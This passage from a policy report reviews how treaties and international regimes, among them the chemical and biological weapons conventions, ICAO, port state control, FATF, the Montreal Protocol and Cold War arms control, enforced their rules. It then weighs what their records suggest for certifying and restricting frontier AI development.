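Syria joined the treaty in October 2013 to avoid American airstrikes. Two months earlier, a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, had killed more than 1,000 people, according to American intelligence. Russia and the United States negotiated a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and foreign ships carried the most dangerous ones out of the country during the civil war. By August 2014 the OPCW had verified the destruction of the declared sarin ingredients and mustard agent.

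The declaration was incomplete, and the attacks continued. Syrian forces used chlorine, which the schedules don't list because it has so many peaceful uses, and later used sarin again. OPCW staff kept questioning the government about gaps in its account. By 2024 they had resolved only seven of the 26 issues they had raised. They could show that the account was inconsistent, but they couldn't search the country for weapons without the government's cooperation.

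Finding out who was responsible for the attacks required a further political decision. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW, which blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and the Islamic State group for two. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed proposals to extend the investigation, and it lapsed in November 2017.

The OPCW's members then moved the job to the OPCW itself, where no state has a veto. At a special session in June 2018, they voted 82 to 24 to let its staff identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. In 2020 the new team reported reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces had carried out several attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* notes that the agency's staff had never formally accused a member of using chemical weapons. In April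 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights.

Majority voting therefore got around the veto that had stopped the joint investigation and, in other cases, nuclear enforcement. But it has opponents among the major powers. China Daily (2025) reported that Wang Daxue, head of China's delegation to the OPCW's 2025 conference, complained that governments were abandoning consensus and calling for votes too readily. Delegations at the conference were also still arguing about the agency's role in naming perpetrators, which the director-general addressed in the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025). If an AI agency needed the United States and China as members, they might not accept a system in which smaller states could outvote them.

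The suspension was also a weak punishment. A government fighting for its survival was unlikely to give up useful weapons to recover a vote in The Hague. Other states imposed more serious penalties through sanctions and American-led airstrikes in 2017 and 2018. Syria had agreed to disarm only because the United States was threatening to attack and Russia was pressing it to accept a deal.

After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, inspectors had a government that wanted to help them. In May 2026 they found 42 undeclared aerial bombs, and in August they verified that the bombs had been destroyed. According to The Times of Israel's *Syria has started destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials, UN envoy says*, the head of the UN disarmament office said this was the first destruction of Syrian chemical munitions that the OPCW had verified since 2014. In *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation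 in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, a report for Syria's state news agency, Ibrahim (2026) adds that an OPCW team found more suspected weapons equipment in November.

Other members have now restored Syria's rights, the American envoy told the Security Council in September (Anews, *Syria announces 1st chemical materials destruction since fall of Assad regime*, 2026). At the same meeting, Syria's envoy complained that Israeli attacks had delayed the work and endangered the inspectors. He also said that Syria was preparing its first court hearing over the use of chemical weapons (The National, *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era*, 2026). Russia's ambassador still questioned the OPCW's findings against Assad.

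Finding the bombs confirmed that the inspectors had been right to doubt Syria's declaration. But they could not find what was missing until the government changed, about ten years after the declared stockpile was gone. National courts may now be able to punish individuals, which the OPCW cannot do, but they could not have done so while the people giving the orders controlled the state.

### The biological treaty and its four officials

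The biological treaty requires each member to ban biological weapons under its own law. It has no inspectors, and members have only agreed to exchange yearly reports on subjects such as high-security laboratories and disease outbreaks. In recent years, little more than half of them have sent one. An Implementation Support Unit in Geneva collects the reports and organises meetings. It began with three staff in 2006 and now has four.

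A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of breaking the treaty can call a meeting or complain to the Security Council, where the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The Security Council received its first formal complaint in 2022, when Russia accused the United States of running a military biological programme in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted to investigate. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Most governments considered the accusation baseless, but the treaty had no standing body of experts that could examine it and report.

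The Soviet Union had already shown that a major power could ignore the treaty completely. It kept the treaty's official records jointly with the United States and Britain. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but Soviet leaders greatly expanded their programme after signing, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. The programme eventually involved tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons.

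In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but they had no right to inspect the plant, and some independent scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. The scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear to Western governments only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

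Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's biological sites. The visits stopped within a few years, after disputes about access and what counted as a military site, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories. The United States still accuses Russia of having an offensive programme, which Russia denies. Outsiders know very little about what became of the Soviet biological programme, whereas the destruction of the declared Russian and American chemical arsenals was at least verified.

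### Twenty-five years without inspectors

In the 1990s, members of the biological treaty negotiated a protocol that would have required declarations, allowed visits to laboratories and created an agency like the OPCW. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its officials argued that inspections would probably miss a hidden weapons programme while exposing the secrets of American companies and biodefence research. The talks ended that year without agreement because of the American objections, but other governments had also tried to weaken the draft, and some wanted it to loosen export controls.

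Members returned to the subject in 2022 and set up a working group on strengthening the treaty. In February 2026 they broadly agreed that the treaty's next five-yearly conference, in 2027, should create another group on compliance and verification. According to CBW Events, they could not agree on what that group should cover. The United States wanted it to focus on the ban on developing, making and keeping weapons and on the duty to destroy existing ones. Others wanted it to cover the whole treaty, including the promise to share biological technology for peaceful purposes. Delegations also disagreed about whether to mention legally binding measures.

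By the end of the August session, members had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report. That figure overstates how close they were, because any government could still block the whole text and the remaining part included disputes that had lasted for decades. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) identifies Russia and Iran as the main objectors in recent sessions, though the United States also resisted several proposals. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes export controls as one of the most contested issues. Some countries want easier access to biological technology, while others insist on their right to refuse sales that might help a weapons programme.

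The working group left itself five days, from 7 to 11 December 2026, to finish negotiating. Its chair warned that some measures might otherwise have to wait until the conference after next, in 2032. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, feared that the process could "implode" if the group failed. Even success would only lead to more talks about verification. This is a warning to any government that hopes to add inspectors to an AI agreement later, because any single member of the biological treaty has been able to block their addition for a quarter of a century.

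### A duty on every state to legislate

In 2004 the Security Council tried to close gaps in national enforcement with Resolution 1540. It requires every UN member to pass and enforce laws that stop terrorists, smugglers and other private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also secure dangerous materials and control their export. The resolution binds even countries that have refused to join the weapons treaties, and it took effect without ratification by national governments.

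States had six months to report on what they had done, and most missed the deadline. By 2022, about 185 of the 193 UN members had sent at least one report. A Security Council committee, helped by a small team of experts, compares the reports with the resolution's requirements. It also matches countries that need legal or technical help with others that offer it. The Council has extended the committee's mandate to 2032.

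This is a good record of reporting but weaker evidence of enforcement. A country can report that it has passed a law even if it hasn't prosecuted anyone or trained its customs officers. The committee has no inspectors to check and can't impose penalties. Many governments, particularly in poorer countries, still lack some of the controls the resolution requires.

Resolution 1540 offers a possible model for AI rules aimed at private developers. The Security Council could oblige every state to license large training runs, which would leave companies fewer places to escape regulation. All five permanent members would have to agree, and smaller countries might resent laws imposed by a body in which they have little say. Such a resolution would also do nothing about a government that trained a forbidden model itself, just as Resolution 1540 deals with private groups and leaves states' weapons programmes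 to the treaties.

### Why the two records are hard to compare

An agency like the OPCW might not have stopped the Soviet biological programme, despite the OPCW's success with declared chemical stockpiles, because a ban on biological weapons is much harder to verify. A military chemical arsenal contains thousands of tonnes of material, while a small frozen sample of bacteria can produce a new stock within days or weeks. Vaccine plants use much of the equipment a weapons programme needs, and the operators can sterilise it before inspectors arrive.

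Many governments may also have complied with both treaties because they did not want the weapons. Germs act slowly and may infect the attacker's own population, while gas masks and protective clothing make chemical weapons less effective against trained soldiers. CBW Events credits the biological treaty with a major part in preventing the spread of biological weapons over the past half-century. The treaty may well have strengthened the taboo against them, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the weapons' disadvantages.

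The treaties also come from different periods. Governments negotiated the biological treaty during the Cold War, when the Soviet Union rejected intrusive inspections. They completed the chemical treaty after the Cold War, when Moscow was more willing to admit foreign inspectors. Better relations may therefore explain both why countries let inspectors in and why they destroyed their stockpiles.

Counting violations is misleading because inspectors make violations easier to discover. The chemical treaty has several well-documented breaches partly because the OPCW could analyse samples and question governments. The biological treaty has fewer, but the Soviet programme ran for more than fifteen years before a defector revealed its extent, and other programmes may have gone undetected.

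A trained frontier AI model can be copied as easily as a bacterial culture can be grown, but the largest data centres are more like chemical plants, which inspectors can visit. The OPCW's record therefore supports inspecting large data centres more strongly than it supports inspecting every place where a copied model might run.

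## Case history: aviation, shipping, finance and ozone rules that states enforce

National enforcement has its best record in commercial fields. Governments police their own airlines, shipowners, banks and chemical factories under shared international rules. If a government does this badly, its companies can lose access to foreign airports, harbours, banks or customers. A common body or treaty still sets the rules in each field, but other states impose the penalties.

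| Field | Who sets the rules | Who finds failures | What a violator can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | ICAO auditors and foreign regulators | New air routes |
| Shipping | International Maritime Organization (IMO) | IMO auditors and port inspectors | Use of a ship, or access to ports |
| Finance | Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Evaluators from other countries | Easy dealings with foreign banks |
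| Ozone | Members of the Montreal Protocol | Governments' own reports and atmospheric scientists | Trade in the controlled chemicals |

### Aviation: rating the regulator

In late 1944, more than 50 countries met in Chicago to agree on rules for international flights. The United States, which led the world in aircraft production, wanted open competition. Britain feared that American airlines would dominate and wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. According to a 2026 essay in the newsletter Regroup Playbook, the delegates never really settled this dispute, and left landing rights to deals between countries. They agreed much more easily on weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences. The resulting Chicago Convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which began work in 1947.

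ICAO keeps its standards in 19 technical annexes. It audits each government's oversight of aviation and publishes the results, but it cannot ground an aircraft. National regulators license pilots and airlines, and they can refuse foreign ones. China, for example, accepts a foreign pilot's licence only if the issuing country's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began checking foreign regulators after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel near New York in 1990 and 73 people died. The FAA's *Order 8430.24A* explains that the programme assesses a country's aviation authority, not its individual airlines. Officials examine eight elements, including the country's aviation laws, its technical staff, its licensing and how it resolves safety problems. A country that meets ICAO's standards is in Category 1, and its airlines can open routes to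 the United States and sell seats jointly with American partners. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing American routes but cannot add any.

In October 2018, the FAA reassessed Costa Rica, which had been in Category 1 since 1996. It discussed the results with Costa Rican officials the following February and then lowered the rating. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that Costa Rican airlines could continue any existing service to the United States but not start new ones. The penalty therefore did not stop the flights whose oversight the FAA had just found inadequate.

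Losing Category 1 does more harm to a country's airlines when they depend on the American market. The FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021, and Mexican airlines could not add American routes for 28 months, until Mexico changed its aviation law and regained Category 1 in September 2023. Airlines facing such a restriction have a strong commercial reason to press their government for a better regulator.

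Sometimes a state fails because it lacks capacity, as Chayes and Chayes would expect, and an audit can then lead to help as well as exclusion. After a 2016 audit in Kyrgyzstan, ICAO staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials.

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes tested whether national enforcement would work against the system's most powerful member. The FAA had approved the aircraft after leaving much of the safety work to Boeing's employees. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft one day after the second crash, the European Union after two days and the FAA after three. Foreign regulators did not need a vote at ICAO to ban an American aircraft from their airspace. They also decided for themselves when it was safe to fly again. The FAA cleared it in November 2020, but Chinese airlines did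 not resume commercial flights with it until January 2023. National enforcement worked quickly in this case, but only after two disasters that nobody could hide.

### Shipping: ports that correct bad flags

Every merchant ship sails under the flag of the country that registers it. That country must make sure the ship meets IMO safety rules, although it often has private companies do the surveys. Owners can choose among many flags, and some countries attract them with low taxes, cheap registration and light labour rules. Critics call these flags of convenience. A company in Virginia runs Liberia's registry, for example. A registry earns fees from the owners it is supposed to police, and it may have little other connection with them.

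Ports provide a second check. Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), a 1982 agreement among mostly European maritime authorities, inspectors board foreign ships and examine things like fire doors, lifeboats and crew contracts. If they find serious faults, they can detain the ship until the owner fixes them, and each day of detention costs the owner money. Ports apply the main safety treaties even to ships from countries that never joined, so an owner gains nothing by registering a ship in one of them.

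Members of the Paris MoU carried out 16,474 ship inspections in 2025 and found faults in 9,879 of them, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). They detained ships 688 times, or in 4.18 per cent of inspections, and banned ships from their ports 19 times.

The members also rate each flag by its detentions over three years. The Paris MoU's *Explanatory note* (2026) sets an allowable detention rate of 7 per cent, with a margin for chance. For a flag with N inspections and p = 0.07, the two limits are

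Np ± [0.5 + 1.645√(Np(1 − p))].

A flag goes on the Black List if its ships have more detentions than the upper limit, and on the White List if they have fewer than the lower limit. Cameroon's ships had 44 detentions in 138 inspections from 2023 to 2025, compared with an upper limit of 15 and the roughly 10 expected at a 7 per cent detention rate.

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Rate | List |
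|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1,163 | 15 | 1.3% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands are the best-known flags of convenience, and their ships accounted for more than a third of all inspections. All three are on the White List and have a reason to stay there. Port inspectors visit low-risk ships less often, so a low-risk rating helps a registry attract owners. A ship can get that rating only if its flag is on the White List and has submitted evidence of an IMO audit. National port inspections and the central IMO audit therefore reinforce each other.

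The worst flag states have responded much less. Comoros, Tanzania and Togo had the most bans between 2016 and 2018, according to Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Annual Report 2018 Published*, and all three are still on the Black List. A registry that makes its money from owners of bad ships may lose more by improving than by staying on the list.

Average detention rates are hard to interpret because inspectors concentrate on ships they consider risky. The Paris rate rose from about 3 per cent in 2019 to 4.18 per cent in 2025, and the members could not trace the increase to any one kind of fault. Around the Black Sea, where Russia and Ukraine are at war, the rate under a separate agreement was 6.78 per cent, its highest since 2007, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*. The Tokyo MoU, the Asia-Pacific equivalent, credits its inspections with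 reducing accidents, noting that casualty and detention rates fell together, according to World Ports' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*. But newer and better ships would lower both rates even if inspections had no effect.

A shipowner can escape the system by staying out of strict ports. The Paris MoU warns of substandard ships that pass through its members' coastal waters without calling at a port, and of "false flags", where a ship claims a registration it does not have. Some tankers carrying sanctioned Russian oil do both. They can keep trading because other countries still buy their cargo.

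### Finance: a list without legal force

The G7 governments founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it now also sets standards against terrorist financing. No treaty gives it power over its members. Evaluators visit each country and judge both its laws and how well they work in practice. FATF can put a country with serious weaknesses on its "grey list", which means the country has promised to correct them by agreed dates and accepts closer monitoring. The "black list" is for the worst cases, currently Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

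Governments and banks then turn the lists into penalties. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains that an American bank's obligations come from US law rather than from FATF, though the bank considers the lists when it assesses risk. Regulators elsewhere also pass the lists on to firms. The New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), for instance, tells firms to keep up to date with them. Payments to and from a listed country may take longer and cost more because foreign banks ask more questions.

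Côte d'Ivoire went on FATF's grey list on 25 October 2024. allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) reports that the government then strengthened its supervision of banks, made it easier to find out who owned companies, and investigated and prosecuted more money laundering cases. In June 2026 FATF judged that the country had substantially completed its reform plan. Evaluators visited to confirm this, and the country left the list on 30 October 2026.

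Such reforms are common. Between October 2025 and October 2026, FATF removed ten countries, including Nigeria, South Africa and Algeria, from the grey list after they completed their plans. But FATF itself decides when a plan is complete, and some of these governments might have reformed anyway. In a 2019 study, the political scientist Julia Morse compared listed and unlisted countries and found that listing made governments quicker to pass adequate laws against terrorist financing.

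There is also evidence that listing is expensive. In 2021 Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated that grey-listing reduced the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its GDP. They controlled for many other differences between countries, but the estimate is still open to the same selection problem as research on treaties, because a government that neglects financial crime may also deter investors in other ways. Some of the lost capital may also have been criminal money, which the rules are meant to keep out.

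Passing laws is easier than enforcing them. In The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*, FATF's president reported that 84 per cent of the outcomes FATF had assessed in the least developed countries showed low effectiveness. FATF can measure this because its evaluators check how well laws work in practice as well as whether they exist. A system that counted only laws would rate many of these countries far too highly.

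FATF listing does little to a government that has already lost most of its access to foreign banks, such as North Korea's. It is also unlikely to be used against the United States, which is at the centre of the banking system. In 2016, FATF gave the United States the lowest possible rating for transparency about company ownership, but never put it on the grey list. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to report their owners, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025. FATF has adopted a new evaluation of the United States, due for publication in December 2026.

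### Ozone: a violation that scientists found in the air

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the agreement and later stop selling to them, which made staying out less attractive. Richer members also agreed in 1990 to pay for poorer ones to change their factories. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every country eventually joined, so the trade ban no longer affects any country and the protocol depends on members obeying it.

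Each member of the Montreal Protocol reports its own production, and by 2010 the reports showed that CFC production had ended. Scientists expected the amount of CFC-11, a gas used in insulating foam, to fall faster in the following years, but by 2013 it was falling more slowly. Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported the problem in May 2018. They estimated emissions from atmospheric readings at remote stations around the world. The gas breaks down at a roughly known rate, so a slower fall in concentration implied that someone was releasing more of it.

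Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced the source of the CFC-11 by measuring polluted air at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan and using weather models to work out where it had come from. The Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase in emissions, and the pattern pointed to new production rather than leaks from old foam. In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already reported that 18 Chinese companies admitted using CFC-11.

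The Chinese government cracked down on illegal production after these investigations, according to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*. Emissions then fell back to about their earlier level, as the figures in NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021), from the US government's atmospheric research agency, show:

| CFC-11 emissions, thousand tonnes a year | 2008–2012 | Peak years (2014 to 2017 or 2018) | 2019 |
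|---|---|---|---|
| World | 56 ± 10 | 70 ± 10 | 52 ± 10 |
| Eastern China | 7.2 ± 1.5 | 15 ± 4 | 5 ± 1 |

Eastern China accounted for about 60 per cent of the global fall in CFC-11 emissions, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 90 per cent. Scientists have not located the rest because there are large gaps between their monitoring stations. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, say only that action by Chinese industry and government "perhaps" explains why the ozone layer escaped a substantial delay in its recovery. Their caution is sensible because some of the decline may have come before the public alarm. Emissions of two chemicals associated with making CFC-11 fell a year or two before emissions of CFC-11 itself, which suggests that production declined during 2017 and 2018.

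Even so, this is a strong case for national enforcement with independent detection. Other members did not cut off trade with China, and no international inspector closed a factory. Chinese authorities missed or tolerated the violation for about five years, then acted when foreign scientists made it impossible to ignore. They also had little reason to protect the factories, since substitutes for CFC-11 existed. The delay left roughly 75,000 tonnes of the illegal gas in foam in eastern China, and it will leak out slowly over many years.

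### The proposal to certify countries for civilian AI

Trager and colleagues modelled jurisdictional certification on the aviation, shipping and finance regimes. An International AI Organization would agree on minimum safety standards with national regulators and issue the certificates. To get one, a country would need laws that met the standards and a regulator able to enforce them.

The organisation might require each country to issue three kinds of licence:

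- One would cover the development and release of models above a set amount of computing, for example 10^24 operations. The developer would tell the regulator in advance what data and hardware it planned to use, and would test the system's risks or have an outside body test them.
- Another would cover companies that train such models. They would have to show that their security was good and that they had followed the rules before.
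- Data centres with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips would also need a licence. Their operators would account for the chips they bought, turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who were training frontier models.

The licence for data centres works rather like port inspection. A developer that dislikes its home regulator could rent computers in another country, but if that country is certified, the data centre operator there must also check the developer's licence.

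Certified countries would have to ban imports of an uncertified country's chatbots and of products designed with its models, such as a medical device made in a third country. Their export bans could cover models and other AI products as well as chips. Customs officers can recognise a chip but have no obvious way to tell which model helped design a device. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical products.

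In the stronger version of the plan, a country must write these trade bans into its own law to keep its certificate. A government that kept trading with an uncertified country while others enforced the ban would risk losing its own access to certified markets. But a very large market might leave the system. Its trading partners would then have to choose between that market and their certificates, and enough of them might choose the market to make the system collapse.

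Smaller countries could ask the organisation to monitor their companies while their own authorities imposed any penalties. Countries with the most advanced companies would inspect those companies themselves to protect trade secrets. But people who write safety standards for the newest models need to know a good deal about how developers build them, so the organisation could still leak secrets. Trager and colleagues also doubt whether it should belong to the UN, because they think the permanent members of the Security Council agree less about AI than about aviation or nuclear power. One of their suggestions is to reserve board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA does for those most advanced in nuclear technology.

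The proposal leaves out AI that a state builds under its direct authority for military, intelligence or similar purposes. Trager and colleagues think arms control would take too long to wait for, but they hope civilian rules will provide methods for later military agreements. American companies also invested far more in AI than the US government did in 2022, about $47 billion compared with about $3 billion. The older regimes make similar exceptions. The Chicago Convention does not apply to military aircraft, and port inspectors do not board foreign warships. The exception for AI is riskier because a government could use it to continue the most dangerous work in secret, whereas an untested military aircraft mostly endangers the people near it.

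The proposal cites Hoffman and colleagues' results for trade and finance treaties as evidence that trade penalties work. But their study did not test whether trade penalties make countries obey treaties on other subjects. The Montreal Protocol and FATF are better evidence, since both use markets to enforce rules that serve another purpose.

### The 2026 case for aviation as a model

By 2026 the idea of an "ICAO for AI" had new supporters. Regroup Playbook argues that aviation is a better guide than nuclear control because governments restricted nuclear technology from the beginning, while AI, like flying, is already part of ordinary life. The essay proposes one worldwide set of safety rules, with disputes over export controls and computing power left to smaller groups of countries. The Chicago delegates took a similar approach, agreeing on air traffic control and leaving routes to separate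 negotiations.

The essay also recommends that AI companies report accidents and near misses, as airlines do. Aviation investigators try to find causes rather than assign blame. Pilots and manufacturers can admit honest mistakes without fear that a court will use their reports against them, though regulators still punish gross negligence and deliberate misconduct. Shared definitions make reports from different countries comparable. Such a system could help with AI well before governments agreed on any penalties, and it would not require rivals to reveal their most valuable methods.

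The aviation model is less convincing as a way to enforce strict limits. ICAO could write standards because engineers broadly agreed on what made a flight safe, and crashes made their mistakes obvious. But the essay itself points out that companies wanting to audit AI models have no globally recognised benchmark to use. The essay would also keep export controls separate from safety rules, whereas Trager and colleagues would use them to enforce those rules. An AI organisation that copied ICAO without the trade penalties might produce good standards that a government could ignore with little consequence.

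### How far exclusion would work on frontier AI

All four regimes depend on shared rules, and three have a central body that audits or evaluates countries. Without ICAO's standards, the FAA would judge Costa Rica by purely American rules, and Costa Rica could more easily dismiss the result as protectionism. The regimes are good evidence that states can do without a global agency to punish violators, but no evidence that they can manage without common standards and outside checks.

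Most members of these regimes also want to follow the rules. Airlines sell more tickets when passengers feel safe, and banks gain little from a reputation for laundering money. The regimes' success is therefore better evidence that national enforcement would work for a duty to test AI models, especially if customers prefer tested products, than for a limit on training.

Exclusion is weakest against the United States and China, the countries that matter most. The United States received more than half of the private AI investment in fifteen leading countries in 2022, and China received another 15 per cent. Other countries could close their markets to an American company, as they did to Boeing's aircraft, but they could not threaten to cut the United States off from chips that its own companies design. American export controls already restrict China's supply of advanced chips, so a certification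 body would have less leverage over China unless it could offer to restore some of that supply. Certification could do more to stop smaller countries that depend on imported chips from becoming the AI equivalent of shipping's flags of convenience.

Enforcement is also slow. Côte d'Ivoire took two years to leave the grey list and Mexico took 28 months to recover its aviation rating, while the CFC-11 violation lasted about five years before scientists announced it. Those delays were tolerable because a weak bank supervisor or a leaking foam factory does its damage gradually. An untested AI model could spread around the world within days of its release, and withdrawing a country's certificate would not recall it. Regulators would need the power to block a model immediately, as they did when they grounded the 737 MAX, but they would have to use it before the first disaster.

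## The record of major powers in giving up technologies they wanted

Major powers have sometimes agreed to give up weapons they already had or could soon have built. An agreement to limit frontier AI would require much the same of the United States and China. No supranational body made a power comply in any of these past cases. The powers mostly monitored one another, and they kept their promises for as long as they preferred the limit to an arms race.

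In the table, demand for a weapon is high if governments were spending heavily on it and their armed forces considered it central. It is low if few commanders would have missed it. These ratings are judgements, and another historian might rate some weapons a step higher or lower.

| Case | How much powers wanted it | Did they have it? | Who verified | Who enforced | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
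| Battleships (Washington treaty) | High | Yes | Rivals, from outside | Rivals, by threatening to build more | 1922–1936 |
| US biological weapons | Fairly low | Yes | Nobody outside the United States | The US government | Since 1969 |
| Missile launchers (SALT) | High | Yes | Rivals, mainly by satellite | Rivals, by threatening to build more | 1972–1986 |
| Missile defences (ABM) | Medium in 1972, high in Washington by 2001 | Partly | Rivals, mainly by satellite | Rivals, by threatening to build more | 1972–2002 |
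| Medium-range missiles (INF) | High | Yes | Rivals, by satellite and inspection | Rivals, by threatening to build more | 1988–2019 |
| Long-range nuclear weapons (START, New START) | High | Yes | Rivals, by satellite and inspection | Rivals, by threatening to build more | 1994–2026, with a gap in 2009–2011 |
| Nuclear tests | Medium | Yes | States and an international sensor network | Each state, and fear of rivals' tests | Since the 1990s |
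| Blinding lasers | Low | Early models | Nobody | Each state | Since 1995 |
| Landmines and cluster munitions | Medium | Yes | – | – | The United States, Russia and China never joined the bans |

The three surviving limits cover things that were in low or moderate demand. All the limits on weapons that major powers badly wanted have ended, the longest after about thirty years. A handful of famous cases cannot prove a general rule, but their histories help explain the pattern.

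### Battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were each building battleships, the most powerful weapons of the time, that they could barely afford. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 large warships, many of them unfinished, if the others made comparable cuts. The resulting treaty fixed the tonnage of large warships in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75 for Britain, the United States, Japan, Italy and France. Scharre and Lamberth write in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) that the five governments hoped to freeze the balance of power and avoid a race that would exhaust them all for no lasting gain.

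Japan had wanted seven tons for every ten American ones and settled for six. American codebreakers were reading its negotiators' instructions, so Hughes knew how low a ratio Japan would accept. In return for Japan's concession, the United States agreed not to build new fortifications on Guam or in the Philippines, which made Japan safer in its own waters.

The navies then competed in cruisers. The treaty limited the size of these ships, but there was no limit on their number until a second agreement in 1930. Japan and Italy built some over the size limit. British dockyard workers discovered one in 1936, when an Italian cruiser came to Gibraltar for repairs. By then the system was ending anyway. Japan had long resented its smaller share and let the treaties expire at the end of that year. The other powers could respond only by building more ships, and a new treaty between Britain, France and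 the United States allowed them to do so if Japan stayed out.

### American biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. It already had a stockpile and a factory in Arkansas. The military had released germs upwind of caged monkeys in Pacific trials, and the results suggested that such weapons could infect people over a very large area.

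Nixon's officials and scientific advisers still thought germ weapons had little military value. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, and their spread depends on the weather, so a commander could not rely on them in battle. The United States could also deter a biological attack with its nuclear weapons. Germ weapons are cheap, so their spread would mainly have helped poorer countries threaten richer ones. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, wanted to keep the option, but Nixon overruled them.

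The United States destroyed its biological weapons stockpile in the early 1970s without foreign inspectors. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in defiance of Nixon's order. Domestic oversight corrected this breach after five years, but a foreign government would have had little chance of finding it. Soviet officials reportedly assumed that the Americans had hidden their programme, while the Soviet Union greatly expanded its own. Inspectors might have weakened that excuse, but they probably wouldn't have reduced the Soviet desire for the weapons.

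### Missiles and missile defences

The first agreements to limit American and Soviet missiles came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). In 1972 the two countries froze the number of launchers for their long-range missiles. Each monitored the other's compliance through national technical means, mainly satellites, and both promised not to interfere with them or deliberately hide launchers. Satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads inside a missile, so the agreement did not limit warheads. Both countries then fitted several warheads to each missile, and their arsenals kept growing. A second agreement, in 1979, never came into force, but both sides broadly observed it until the United States exceeded its limits in 1986.

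The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range ballistic missiles. A defence might tempt its owner to strike first, and the other side could respond by building more missiles. American support for the technology was weak. In 1969 a Senate attempt to block the planned American system had failed by a single vote. The treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defended sites each, and they reduced this to one each in 1974. The United States closed its site in 1976, within months of completing it.

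In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards, and this one was far inland. Soviet officials insisted it was for tracking objects in space. They admitted the violation in 1989 and then demolished the radar. A joint commission had discussed such disputes from the beginning, but like the START commission it could not overrule either country.

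The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 of them, more than two-thirds of which were Soviet. Soviet leaders had only recently deployed many of these missiles, but the treaty also removed American missiles in West Germany that could hit Soviet targets within minutes. American and Soviet inspectors watched the destruction and visited each other's bases, and some lived outside the other country's missile factories. The START treaties used similar inspections to verify large cuts in long-range weapons, and no global agency took part in any of these treaties.

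### How the missile treaties ended

The United States announced in 2001 that it would leave the ABM Treaty because it wanted defences against missiles from North Korea and Iran. It gave the required six months' notice, so there was no breach to punish. The INF Treaty ended after a violation. In 2014 the United States formally accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. Routine inspections under the treaty had stopped in 2001. In January 2019 Russia showed foreign officials part of the missile system, but American diplomats stayed away because a display could not prove the missile's range. The United States left the treaty that August.

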